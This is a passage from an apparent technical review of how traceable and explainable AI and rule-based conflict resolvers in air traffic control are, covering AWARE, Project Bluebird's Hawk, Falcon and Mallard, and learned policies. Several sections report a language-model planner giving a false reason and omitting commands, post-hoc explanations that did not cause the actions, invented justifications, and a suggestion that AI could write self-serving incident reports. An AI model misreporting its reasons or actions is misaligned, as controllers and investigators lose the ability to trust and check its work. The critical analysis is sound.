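| FLIGHT3 | Stay at 27,800 ft | None |
| FLIGHT4 | Climb to 30,000 ft | Yes |

The planner wrote that this would keep all the conflicting aircraft at least 2,000 feet apart, but FLIGHT1 would be only 1,200 feet from FLIGHT2 and 1,600 feet from FLIGHT3. Both gaps exceed the usual 1,000-foot minimum, so the plan could have worked even though the reason it gave was false. But the executor never told FLIGHT1 and FLIGHT3 to hold their levels. If either was climbing or descending, it would continue, while a controller who had read the plan would think that all four levels were settled.

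Some errors in the library are harder to notice. In the published example, the agent turned one aircraft 30 degrees, checked after a monitoring period of 10, still found a conflict, and then sent the other aircraft down 2,000 feet. The entry labels the turn "don't" on the grounds that it had not changed the converging paths enough. If the period was 10 seconds, an airliner at cruising speed would have completed only about a third of the turn. The turn might have worked, but later agents read in the entry that the descent resolved the conflict. The Llama agents sometimes followed such entries blindly and created new conflicts.

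The model wrote the library's reasons after the conflict was over, so they are post-hoc explanations and cannot have caused the commands they describe. A reason in a plan comes before the command and is part of the input that produces it, so it can affect the outcome, but it may not. The planner might write "descend B, because the level below is free" and still choose the same descent if the reason were deleted.

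Developers can test whether a stated reason caused a command by altering or deleting the reason, rerunning the model from that point, and checking whether the command changes. They can also move aircraft in the simulated traffic, as they would to test any other learned policy. Andriuškevičius and Sun report neither test. Newer models would be unlikely to confuse 500 feet with 2,000, but the reasons they state might still not be the actual causes of their commands. Controllers will also find it harder to spot an occasional false reason among many true ones.

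### AWARE's fixed fields

AWARE, a SESAR project, is building an AI assistant for en-route controllers. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's conflict resolver, which uses hand-written rules and no machine learning.

The program predicts paths up to 15 minutes ahead and finds where each pair of aircraft will be closest. To compare vertical and horizontal distances, it converts feet to NM at a rate of 5 NM per 1,000 feet. Besides conflicts, it reports a "situation of interest" if two aircraft will pass within 10 NM and 1,000 feet of each other.

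The program starts looking for a resolution 10 minutes before the closest point. Depending on the situation, it can have either aircraft climb early to its planned level, fly direct to a later waypoint, delay or interrupt a climb or descent, or move up or down by 1,000 or 2,000 feet. It tests each option against the other traffic three times, assuming that the manoeuvre starts now, in 15 seconds or in 30 seconds. An option counts as free of conflict only if it passes all three tests. The result expires after 30 seconds, and the program recalculates if the conflict remains.

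Written rules then rank the options that work. They favour manoeuvres that cause no later conflict and need no second clearance to return the aircraft to its route. The next criteria are efficiency, the size of any level change, which aircraft is further from the conflict, and how little the route changes.

For each option, the program fills in fixed fields, such as which aircraft should manoeuvre, whether the solution is free of conflict and, if not, which other aircraft is in the way. One published case has the same structure as the crossing of A, B and C. An aircraft with the callsign prefix EWG is cruising at FL 370, and another, EZS, is descending towards it from FL 390. In two minutes they will pass 1.5 NM apart at almost the same level. A third aircraft, AFR, is at FL 380.

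| Aircraft | Manoeuvre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EWG | Direct to second waypoint | Valid |
| EWG | Direct to third waypoint | Valid |
| EWG | Climb 1,000 or 2,000 ft | Conflict with AFR; also passes close to EZS |
| EZS | Direct to second or third waypoint | Conflict with AFR |
| EZS | Descend 1,000 ft, or level off | Conflict with AFR |
| EZS | Descend 2,000 ft | Conflict with EWG |

The program chose the second waypoint for EWG because this changes the route least. The fields also show that EWG will need no further clearance to rejoin its route, and that the next sector has to agree because the waypoint is in that sector. This is close to full traceability because the controller could see the conflict, the alternatives and the aircraft that rules each one out. "Conflict with AFR" is also a faithful reason, because the program enters it only when its own test finds that conflict, and a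 developer can repeat the test and get the same answer.

The table has no row for a descent by EWG to FL 360, apparently because the rules allow only climbs at that stage of the flight. It also has no rows for headings, because the program cannot propose them, so the program could never advise A to turn right 15 degrees.

Suppose a language model handled the same conflict and wrote: "EWG direct to its second waypoint clears EZS. EWG cannot climb because of AFR, and cannot descend because of traffic at FL 360." The table supports everything except the last clause, since it shows no traffic at FL 360. The model may have found an aircraft there, or it may have added the clause because it sounded plausible. The wording would be the same in both cases, so a controller could not detect the gap from the sentence alone, whereas a missing row in the table is visible.

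A language model would be better at handling a question like "Could EWG descend?" With tools like those in the Delft system, it could run a conflict check on that descent and report the result. AWARE's designers would first have to add that option to the program. The model's answer would be trustworthy only if it came from the check, so the display should show the check's result as well as the model's sentence.

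### A solver with a language model on top

A conventional solver can also calculate the resolutions, with a language model used only to choose among them. Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution*, tried this at DLR, the German aerospace centre. Controllers would write their preferences in ordinary language, and the model would filter and rank the solver's solutions accordingly. The model succeeded in most of the small, artificial test cases. If the program accepts only solutions from the solver's list, a ranking mistake gives the controller a solution that the controller likes less, but still one that the solver calculated to be safe.

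A language model could also turn fields like AWARE's into a sentence. An ordinary program should then check every callsign, level and time in the sentence against the fields, because a general score for similarity in meaning would be a poor safeguard. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) warns that average accuracy scores can treat a wrong control value much like a harmless difference in format. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that one common measure of similarity in meaning was almost unrelated to the grade of an individual transmission, because all air traffic phrases resemble each other. The program would catch the invented traffic at FL 360, but not a sentence that gave a true fact as the reason when a different fact had decided the ranking.

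### What controllers asked for

Pérez-Castán and colleagues first ran AWARE's program on Swiss traffic from July 2025, changing entry times to create conflicts. In November 2025 they showed it to controllers at the Malmö control centre in Sweden. A pop-up beside the aircraft's label displayed the chosen manoeuvre, which the controller could accept with a left click or cancel with a right click. The pop-up did not show the table of rejected options, so the researchers could not establish from these sessions whether the reasons in that table help. They report interviews with nine controllers but no acceptance rates.

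The controllers wanted reasons, such as why the program suggested a change of level rather than a turn, early enough to check them. Many wanted several options in quiet traffic, while some would accept a single one when busy. They also wanted to try out a clearance before giving it. They found that the program left out important considerations, including agreements with neighbouring sectors, local habits and the effect of wind. A fixed phrase can describe the program's calculation accurately and still mislead if the calculation omits these.

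In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about 11 purposes for which a controller might want an explanation. They asked the controllers to imagine a busy sector in which an AI system proposes to turn one aircraft and change another's level. They did not build a resolver or attach explanations to any advice.

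| Purpose | Controllers who wanted an explanation, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 |
| Explaining the decision to a supervisor or others | 7 |
| Learning from the system | 6 |
| Understanding different advice for similar conflicts | 6 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the system | 4 |
| Following advice they already agree with | 1 |

The eight controllers ranked safety as the most important of the 11 purposes, and reports and communication with others as the least important. The demand for explanations was therefore strongest in work that can wait until after the conflict. These are opinions about an imagined system, but they fit the reluctance to read explanations during live traffic that TAPAS and ARTIMATION had found.

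Leaving out an explanation when controllers agree with the advice is risky, because they probably check that advice least, as the response times in MUFASA suggested. Even a brief note such as "C at FL 330" might prompt them to look at the radar again.

Using a language model to write reports also calls for caution. Two controllers suggested that AI could write the report in a way that protects them. A language model could do this convincingly, but an investigator needs the fields and times recorded during the event, not a persuasive account written afterwards.

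### Reading beside the radar and the radio

Language models can generate the words quickly. In Ghazanfari and colleagues' test, the typical reply took between 0.26 and 1.74 seconds, depending on the model. An agent that calls several tools in turn takes longer, and slow hardware can make it useless. Andriuškevičius and Sun estimated that an agent running on a university computing cluster would need more than 10 minutes to handle a conflict between four aircraft.

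Reading is harder to speed up. One explanation in the Delft library uses 46 words to convey that a climb helped because two aircraft had been at the same level. Reading it at an ordinary 240 words a minute takes nearly 12 seconds, more than a third of the 30 seconds for which an AWARE solution is valid. In the EWG case, the controller also has to get the next sector's agreement and make the radio call within those 30 seconds.

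Giving the reasons in speech would be worse. Andriuskevicius envisages an agent that gives its commands and reasoning to both controllers and pilots over the radio. Speaking those 46 words would take about 18 seconds, and nobody else could use the frequency during that time. Reasons spoken only to the controller would compete with pilots' readbacks. One participant in Fennedy and colleagues' study preferred text or pictures because speech can be misheard.

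The participants suggested much shorter explanations. One proposed a message giving only the two aircraft and the headings that separate them, and said that "simple keywords are sufficient". Another wanted a "Why?" button that would show text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar. For the EWG case, "EZS 2 min; climb blocked AFR" takes about two seconds to read, and a ring around AFR would show the controller where to look without any words.

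## Project Bluebird: controllers judge two agents by their plans

Researchers in Project Bluebird have put rings of this kind on a simulated radar display, circling the aircraft that a program takes into account, and asked controllers for their opinions of the rings. College instructors have also graded the two programs, Hawk and Falcon, by the standards for human trainees, which gives separate evidence of how much trust the programs deserved. Hawk follows rules that people wrote and Falcon is an optimiser, so neither is a learned policy.

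*Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2021), from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic providers, announced a five-year partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, with £3 million of public research funding. The researchers want to see how far a program can get in controlling a sector by itself, but they told Karp and Iannotta, writing for the magazine *Aerospace America*, that supporting controllers' decisions is the more realistic use in the medium term.

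### A copy of London's airspace

The agents work in BluebirdDT, a simulator described in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026). BluebirdDT reproduces the airspace of the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. Researchers choose one or more sectors for an agent to control, and the simulator replays the recorded traffic everywhere else. When an aircraft enters a chosen sector, it stops following its recorded path and responds to the agent's clearances.

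Controllers do not know an aircraft's weight or exactly how its pilots will fly it, so the simulator can vary how fast each aircraft climbs, descends and cruises. It also gives the agent only a forecast of the wind. Developers can run a single sector at about 50 times normal speed. Controllers can watch at normal speed on a display that resembles their own, take over individual aircraft, and inspect the agent's planned manoeuvres if it has any.

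In an early trial, an agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while controllers handled the sector above. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that the results were "promising", but the instructors who later graded Hawk and Falcon were much less impressed.

The project has also built a reinforcement-learning agent and a planner called Mallard, but the published grades and the display sessions cover only Hawk and Falcon.

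### Hawk's rules and Falcon's plans

Hawk is a decision tree. Its developers wrote the rules after interviewing experts, discussing practice runs with instructors and studying training materials. The main rules keep aircraft separated, and a second set is meant to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising levels. Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance, so it could turn aircraft A right to avoid aircraft B without having worked out when A should turn back.

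Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of waypoints, with a flight level for each. It improves these plans with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. Like ARTIMATION's genetic algorithm, CMA-ES tests many candidates over many rounds, but it produces new ones in a different way:

1. Start from one plan and a range of variation around it.
2. Draw a set of candidate plans at random from that range.
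3. Score each candidate on safety, efficiency and whether the aircraft leave the sector as agreed.
4. Move the starting plan towards the best candidates, and adjust the range to favour combinations of changes that worked well together.
5. Repeat.

The effect of one aircraft's turn depends on what the other does. If A alone turns right 10 degrees, it passes B at 4.9 NM, which is just too close. If both turn right 10 degrees, they pass at 9.8 NM. But if A turns right and B turns left by the same amount, the turns cancel out and the aircraft still meet. A controller who accepted A's half of a joint plan and turned B the other way would bring the conflict back. The flow managers in TAPAS had a similar problem when they applied only some of the planner's measures.

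### The trainees' exam

New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictitious sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues adapted the course for machines over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors. The agents' developers can use the practice exercises freely, but the exam exercises are hidden from them, as they are from trainees.

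Instructors normally grade trainees on six competencies. The exam for agents leaves out communication, because agents send clearances directly to the simulator, and human factors, which include resilience after mistakes. The remaining four are safety (keeping aircraft separated), controlling (the technique of instructing aircraft), planning (anticipating later traffic) and coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed). The agreements between sectors are fixed in advance, so the exam does not test whether an agent can negotiate a new one.

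Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor then read the reports and gave each competency a final grade. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

| Agent and date of the exam | Graded satisfactory | Graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
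| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Revised Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. It got a low grade for controlling because it looked for highly optimised paths, whereas the college teaches orderly, repeatable techniques. Part of that low grade may be a penalty for unfamiliar technique. But predictable technique is also useful in practice, because colleagues have to recognise what an aircraft is doing when they take it over.

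Limited processing power may explain Falcon's grade for planning. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, says that one agent could keep up with the exam only after the researchers limited how far ahead it planned, which sometimes hurt its long-term planning. He attributes this to limited processing power rather than the agent's logic. Cannon does not name the agent, but it was presumably Falcon, because Hawk plans no further than the next clearance.

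In the first round, Hawk missed the agreed exit level three times, once by enough to involve two other sectors. The developers changed its rules to give exit levels more priority, detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In the second round, every aircraft reached its exit level. The developers could change particular rules in response to an instructor's comment, which would be much harder with thousands of trained weights. However, both rounds seem to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other exercises.

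Pepper and colleagues describe the revised Hawk as close to a passing grade. That is true by the number of competencies it met, but the one it did not meet was safety.

The grades depend on judgement, so the researchers also tested whether instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 scenarios, which included runs by both trainees and agents. The mean Spearman's rho between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means two people ranked the items in the same order, 0 means their rankings were unrelated, and −1 means they ranked them in reverse order. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The second figure adds little to the first, because with seven raters a mean rho of 0.59 implies a W of about 0.65.

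Agreement was much higher than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, and about as high for agents as for trainees. But it was only moderate, so another instructor could easily have given a particular run a different grade. The final grades are more dependable because they combine three runs and a second opinion.

### How to fail without losing separation

Falcon never lost separation in its three exercises, but the assessor noted several situations in which it had not ensured separation. One summary for Hawk listed the six failures to ensure separation and an unsafe clearance that Hawk made safe only afterwards, by adding headings.

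A variation on the crossing of A and B shows how this can happen. Suppose C is elsewhere, and A starts 2,000 feet below B and has to climb to 2,000 feet above it. The program expects A to climb at 1,000 feet a minute and clears it to climb the whole way. At that rate, A is 1,000 feet above B after three minutes, while the two are still 22.6 NM apart horizontally. They stay separated throughout.

But A may climb at only 500 feet a minute. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to check the simulator, gives this as the minimum rate in UK airspace. At that rate, A is less than 300 feet above B when they come within 5 NM of each other. Any rate below about 660 feet a minute leads to a loss of separation unless the controller gives another clearance in time. A trainee should stop A's climb 1,000 feet below B until the aircraft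 have passed each other, or turn one of them first.

A single run cannot expose this error if A climbs quickly. BluebirdDT can add random variation in aircraft performance, but the exam omits it because it copies the college's simulator. The instructors therefore had to imagine the slow climb. Developers could find some of these clearances automatically by repeating an exercise with many climb rates. Carvell and colleagues intend to design exercises with such variation.

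### Circles, lines and a list

Procter and colleagues report preliminary findings from the display sessions, in which controllers watched both agents control a simulated sector and said what they were thinking. This think-aloud method shows how people reach a judgement, which a rating out of five does not. It also takes up attention, so nobody could keep it up while separating real traffic.

The researchers chose what to display after discussions with controllers. A green box marks the aircraft the controller is examining, and coloured circles mark the aircraft relevant to it. For Falcon, magenta lines show the planned paths of the selected aircraft and all the relevant ones. For both agents, a scrolling list in the top right corner shows their clearances. Procter and colleagues count the circles as explainability and the plans as interpretability.

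The circles mean different things for the two agents. Hawk circles every aircraft that it classifies as at risk of losing separation with the selected one. Falcon circles the group of aircraft whose plans it optimises together. To build this group, it starts with the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector, finds the aircraft relevant to it, and then adds the aircraft relevant to those. If A enters and conflicts with B, and B is due to descend through C's level, the group would include all three. Such chains could become long in a busy sector.

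Hawk could also fail to circle a relevant aircraft. If it assesses risk only from current clearances, it would not circle C, and a controller considering a descent for B would have to notice C without help.

BluebirdDT has another tool for marking relevant aircraft, and this one uses a learned model. According to Pepper and colleagues, it estimates the work each aircraft will cause the controller and draws blue lines between aircraft that affect each other. Developers could compare these lines with Hawk's circles to find cases worth examining. The circles are the better guide to Hawk's behaviour because the tool's model has no part in choosing Hawk's clearances.

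### What controllers could diagnose

In one case, Hawk circled an aircraft called TomJet because a faster one was behind it on the same path. The controllers saw that the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that TomJet had never been relevant.

At a closing speed of 12 knots, the gap shrinks by 1 NM every five minutes. If the aircraft were 10 NM apart, they would need 25 minutes to come within 5 NM of each other. At 480 knots, they would each fly 200 NM in that time and would probably be in another sector. Hawk's caution may still cause problems, because a program that predicts a conflict where there is none may turn an aircraft or hold it below its preferred level unnecessarily.

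The circle let the controllers point to the pair of aircraft and say what was wrong with the assessment. Without it, they might have noticed an odd clearance but would have had to guess which aircraft had prompted it. A developer could use their diagnosis to find the rule on catching up and check whether it accounts for closing speed. Procter and colleagues do not report whether anyone confirmed the diagnosis this way.

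The display was less helpful with an aircraft called AKK8. Hawk was still vectoring it (directing it by headings) when the controllers thought it should have been back on its own route. One said, "We don't understand why it's still being vectored," and called this over-controlling.

AKK8 was not in danger, but controllers have two aims besides safety, according to Procter and Rouncefield's earlier study. One is orderliness, which includes giving as few instructions as possible, and the other is getting aircraft through the sector quickly. Leaving AKK8 on a heading would probably count against Hawk on both, since the controller has to keep track of an extra instruction and the aircraft returns to its route later.

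The problem was a clearance that Hawk had not given, which neither the circles nor the list could easily have explained. The list contains only actions, and a circle would show that another aircraft was still a concern but not what had to change before AKK8 could return to its route. Hawk also has no longer-term plan that would include AKK8's return. But its decision tree must either contain a condition for ending the vectoring or be missing one that it should have. Displaying a line such as "return to route when clear of traffic by 10 NM" would let the controllers see whether Hawk was waiting for something sensible.

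### Falcon showed more and was harder to read

Falcon's lines show when an aircraft should return to its route, information that was missing for AKK8. The controllers appreciated having complete plans. But one, who saw "pluses and minuses to both", found Falcon's display of its plans for all the other flights "a lot to interpret", whereas Hawk showed immediately which traffic was relevant.

Some of the difficulty arises because Falcon plans for aircraft in groups. If aircraft A turns right only because aircraft B does, showing A's plan alone would hide the reason for the turn. Showing the whole group gives the controller several paths to compare, each with its own times and levels. The plans can also change when another aircraft enters and Falcon optimises a new group, so a plan the controller has just read may no longer apply. A compromise, not tested in the sessions, would be to show the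 selected aircraft's path first and, when the controller asks, add only the aircraft whose plans depend on it.

A display of plans also has a weakness that matters more for safety. Falcon's line for the climbing aircraft would show A passing well above B, because the plan assumes that the aircraft climbs at the expected rate and receives every later clearance. A controller could see that the lines stay apart and miss the fault for which the instructors failed Falcon. To judge whether a plan ensures separation, the controller would also need to see where the aircraft would go if it climbed slowly or received no further instruction. Kent and colleagues' test of each plan without further instructions could supply part of this information.

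Neither display shows the solutions that the agent rejected, so its decisions are only partly traceable. The controllers could trace a clearance back to the traffic that prompted it, but they had to work out for themselves whether B could have descended instead.

### Transparency that lowers trust

With the help of the displays, the controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. One controller described becoming "a lot more negative" when an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, and more so when it happened again. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency lets controllers decide whether to trust an agent but does not guarantee that they will. Controllers may not trust even a transparent and safe agent if it does not control traffic the way they think it should.

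The exam grades suggest that some of this distrust was deserved. A display that made the controllers more confident in an agent that fails to ensure separation would have been a bad one, even if they liked it. ARTIMATION and MAHALO could not test for this effect because they included no deliberately unsound advice. Hawk and Falcon made mistakes of their own, so controllers could find errors that no researcher had planted. But the grades can only be loosely matched to the controllers' judgments, because Procter and colleagues do not say which version of Hawk the controllers saw.

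Lower trust is also not always better. Appropriate reliance would mean doubting Hawk about aircraft that are slowly catching up with others, while still accepting its sound advice elsewhere. The TomJet case supports that specific doubt. The controller who grew steadily more negative described a more general doubt, and might eventually reject good clearances along with bad ones.

The paper doesn't show how common either reaction is, because its evidence is a few quotations and it doesn't report the number of participants, sessions or errors. The controllers had no comparable session without the circles and plans, so they might have noticed some of the same things from the radar alone. They also watched an agent run the sector, although the project's stated purpose is to have agents propose clearances. A controller with 20 seconds to accept or reject a proposed turn may not have time for the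 kind of diagnosis the researchers recorded.

The project already has most of the material for a stronger test. Its instructors have written down errors in recorded runs, such as Hawk's failures to ensure separation. Researchers could replay these runs to other controllers, show the circles and plans to only half of the controllers, and count how many of the errors each group finds. They should also count how many sound clearances each group wrongly criticises.

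### How controllers learn to trust tools and colleagues

Controllers already adjust their trust in each other. They work in watches, groups of about 15 people who share shifts. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) found in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* that controllers may leave some agreements implicit and take shortcuts that save time and fuel when they work with an experienced colleague whose style they know. They make their intentions clearer and work more formally with someone newly qualified. They can rely on a minimum standard from both, because every colleague has passed the same training and qualified on the particular sector.

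An agent that passed the machine course would offer much less than this. For human trainees, a pass only qualifies them for advanced training. The exam does not include radio calls or negotiation, and Medway is not a real sector. Instructors also do not grade whether a colleague could follow what the agent was doing, which is a large part of working together in a watch.

Controllers adjust their trust in tools similarly, as they did with the spurious conflict alerts. They draw on experience and on what they know of how a tool works, and they are trained never to rely on tools alone. In Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), an article by a researcher on the project, one controller recalls that colleagues were nervous when short-term conflict alert was introduced. They soon became confident in it and learned the small minority of situations in which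 its predictions were wrong.

These habits would only partly carry over to an agent. An independent conflict detector can confirm that A and B are converging, but not that turning A right is better than turning B. Knowledge from experience can also go out of date. Someone who had learned that the first Hawk misses exit levels would be wrong about the second. Procter and Rouncefield found that watches differ in how they use the same tools, so one watch may know about a weakness that another has not yet discovered.

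The article in Stuff describes the display of relevant aircraft as a way to "ensure transparency". The sessions don't support a claim that strong, since nobody could explain AKK8. But the article also reports that controllers want such help. One was interested in an agent that makes suggestions, "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea".

Controllers could safely gain experience of an agent in a shadow trial, which the project planned for 2026. The agent would receive live data from the operations room and control digital copies of the aircraft, with no connection for sending clearances to the real ones. Keane and colleagues report that the simulator already receives the live data. The trial would show how the agent handles real traffic, but the copies would diverge from the real aircraft as soon as the agent and the controller made different decisions.

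Procter and Rouncefield describe two ways of working with an agent afterwards: the controller runs the sector and accepts or rejects the agent's recommendations, or the agent runs it and the controller intervenes. The second would give controllers more time to study circles and plans but less practice in separating aircraft. UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep their qualification for a sector. If hours spent supervising an agent counted towards that minimum, a controller could remain qualified while slowly losing the skill to judge the agent's plans. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and continuing to control by hand.

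## Agent Mallard: a planner built so that its choices can be traced

Project Bluebird has also produced Agent Mallard, a rule-based planner designed so that people can look up the reason for every clearance. Kent and colleagues argue that optimisers and learned policies perform well but are hard to verify and explain, while rule-based programs are readable but rarely check that their clearances will stay safe. To try to combine the strengths of both, Mallard follows written rules and simulates every plan before adopting it. The tradeoff is that it has far fewer manoeuvres to choose from than a program that can use any heading.

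### Lanes instead of headings

Mallard works only in systemised airspace, where aircraft follow fixed routes by GPS. Each route has an extra lane 3.5 NM to either side, so the two outer lanes are 7 NM apart. The RNAV1 navigation standard keeps aircraft within 1 NM of their intended track. Two aircraft about to meet head-on can therefore each move to the lane on their right and pass at least 5 NM apart, even if both stray 1 NM toward each other. Lanes also make a radio failure less dangerous, because an aircraft in a lane follows it to the next waypoint, whereas an aircraft on a heading keeps flying in that direction, possibly out of the sector.

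With three tracks (the centreline and the two lanes) and 20 levels, there are 529 ways to make one change to each of two aircraft, compared with more than 8,000 with free headings. Speed changes add some more.

Changing lanes does not resolve every conflict. If aircraft A and B both move one lane to the right at their right-angled crossing, they pass 4.95 NM apart, just short of the minimum. A 15-degree turn by A alone would give 7.4 NM, but Mallard cannot propose that turn, so it would have to change a level or a speed.

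### How Mallard repairs a plan

Every few seconds, Mallard draws up the most efficient plan for each aircraft, ignoring other traffic, and simulates the next hour. A plan is a chain of actions, each with a trigger, an instruction and a condition that marks its completion. For example, an aircraft might return to its route once it is more than 5 NM to the side of another. Because triggers are conditions rather than clock times, the plan still makes sense if wind delays an aircraft.

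If the simulation predicts a conflict, Mallard searches for a repair:

1. Take the earliest conflict and classify it by the two aircraft's vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed. This gives 36 classes.
2. Look up the ranked list of strategies for that class. The library, which draws on controllers' expertise, includes changing lanes, descending, climbing, exchanging levels and following at a matched speed.
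3. Find the action that each aircraft is carrying out when the conflict occurs. Replace only that action and keep the rest of the plan.
4. Simulate the whole sector again. If no conflict remains, adopt the plan.
5. If a conflict remains, repair that one too, up to a limit of three changes in a row.
6. If this fails, undo the latest change and try the next strategy on its list.

To keep the search from looping, an extra rule prevents Mallard from moving an aircraft back to the left after moving it to the right until the conflict has passed. If every combination fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller, which Kent and colleagues count as a failure.

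Each simulation covers the expected course of events, variations in wind, slow replies from pilots, and 15 minutes without further instructions, which tests whether the plan ensures separation. The random variations are only samples, so they are weaker evidence. A plan that fails in 5 per cent of conditions would pass 20 random runs about 36 per cent of the time.

The search could also be slow. With five strategies on every list, Mallard might have to test 155 repaired plans. The simulator runs at 50 times normal speed, so one simulated hour takes 72 seconds. Mallard would need a much faster simulation to finish within a few seconds. Kent and colleagues give no running times, but they suggest testing several strategies in parallel.

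### One conflict and its record

Suppose A and B are on course to meet, C is 1,000 feet below B, and other traffic leaves no room to move C. Suppose also that the list for crossings starts with a descent, followed by a climb. The search would then go like this:

| Change tested | Result of the simulation | What Mallard does |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B meet in five minutes | Looks up the strategies for a level crossing |
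| B descends 1,000 feet | B conflicts with C | Keeps the descent for now and tries to move C |
| C descends or changes lane | Conflicts with other traffic, which a third change does not clear | Undoes the changes to C and B |
| A climbs 1,000 feet | No conflict in any test | Adopts the plan |
| Exchange levels, or match speeds | Not tested | Nothing |

At 500 feet a minute, the climb takes two minutes. Even if the pilot starts a minute late, A reaches the new level about a minute and a half before the aircraft come within 5 NM of each other.

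A controller who asks why B did not descend could get the answer "conflict with C". This reason, like those in AWARE's fields, is faithful because it comes from the program's own test. Kent and colleagues have built a prototype display in which people can replay each conflict and see its class, the chosen strategy and the resulting changes. For full traceability, the record must also keep the failed attempts that the search undoes. The team intends the detailed display for training and analysis. During live traffic, the controller would see the planned paths, the clearances that are due and any conflict alerts, and could ask for more detail.

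Mallard's search stops at the first safe plan, so the record doesn't cover the plans it would have tested next. For an exchange of levels, it shows only that Mallard never tested one. Stopping early can also lead to worse plans. If the level below C were free, Mallard would have B descend, find the conflict with C, have C descend as well, and adopt that plan without testing a climb by A alone, which would have been enough. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that the search does not guarantee the best plan or the fewest changes. A version that went on to test the remaining single changes would find better plans and leave a fuller record, but it would need more computing time.

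### What the developers have tested

The evaluation so far is small. Kent and colleagues took controllers and instructors through example conflicts. They said Mallard's logic broadly matched their own reasoning and suggested changes to the ranking of strategies. In early tests on a few of the trainee exercises, Mallard resolved conflicts without creating new ones. The paper gives no figures for success rates or detours and does not compare Mallard with a learned policy, so for now evidence on how much traceability reduces performance has to come from other systems. The developers plan to put Mallard through the full machine version of the trainee course and compare it with human controllers.

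### The case for learned policies

Mallard cannot invent a manoeuvre, because its library contains only the strategies that experts could name. Because it handles conflicts in pairs, Kent and colleagues also expect that it may not cope with dense clusters of aircraft. A learned policy is not limited to a list of strategies, so it might find that slowing one aircraft slightly, ten minutes early, prevents three conflicts at once.

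Some direct comparisons support this. *Value-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning Framework for Taxiway Routing with Hierarchical Conflict-Aware Observations* (2026) tested a learned router on simulated ground traffic at Changsha airport in China, at up to 1.5 times the traffic of the airport's busiest hour, which had 42 aircraft. The router had substantially fewer conflicts than two path-search methods and a genetic algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) added errors to the reported positions in a test with drones. Its learned policies lost separation less often than modified voltage potential, the geometric method that MAHALO used for its optimised advice.

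*Solution space path planning* measures how requiring simpler paths affects the performance of a single readable planner. The Delft planner searches a grid of waypoints for a path that avoids all other aircraft. In dense traffic, it found safe paths for far fewer aircraft when each was allowed only one turning point, which is easier for people to handle, than when each was allowed five.

The developers also compared ways of detecting conflicts. One draws the blocked areas on the map, so a controller can see why a waypoint is unavailable. With this method, the planner found a safe path for 98.52 per cent of aircraft, compared with 99.67 per cent for a method that calculates the distance at the closest point and draws no areas. That is about 15 failures per 1,000 aircraft instead of three. The method that draws the areas was about three times as fast, so a finer grid might reduce its failures.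 The developers have not compared the planner with a learned policy or tested it in a user study.

### The case for a readable planner

The clearest result in favour of written rules comes from a study of air taxis. In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM*, Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to choose among five altitudes over Austin, Texas. They compared it with a rule that works like a traffic light, letting one stream of traffic through each intersection at a time while the others wait outside. Both controlled traffic in the same 20 scenarios.

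| Average | Written rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation per scenario | 0 | 4.30 |
| Travel time | 635 seconds | 585 seconds |
| Time spent hovering | 93 seconds | 0 |
| Climbs to a higher level per aircraft | 1.45 | 10.63 |

The rule had zero losses of separation because its design makes them impossible. The policy also had to reduce noise, and a version trained only to keep aircraft apart lost separation about once per scenario. But the policies could not match the rule even though they had trained on these scenarios. The rule's main disadvantage would be more serious en route, where airliners cannot hover and would have to fly holding patterns.

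Drones merging to land show a similar trade of safety for speed. In *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues (2026) found that their learned agent landed ten drones faster than a geometric method, modified voltage potential, but with more loss of separation because of a few very bad runs. The comparison was not quite even, because the agent could act only every 50 seconds and the geometric method every 10. Together with the test on noisy positions, this result suggests that the better method depends on the task and the quality of the data.

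None of the comparisons here covers en-route traffic under a controller. The Delft planner's 98.5 per cent is not directly comparable with the 94.1 per cent that *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) reports for a learned resolver in dense traffic, because the two figures come from different traffic and count success differently. The learned resolver was also compared with other learned policies.

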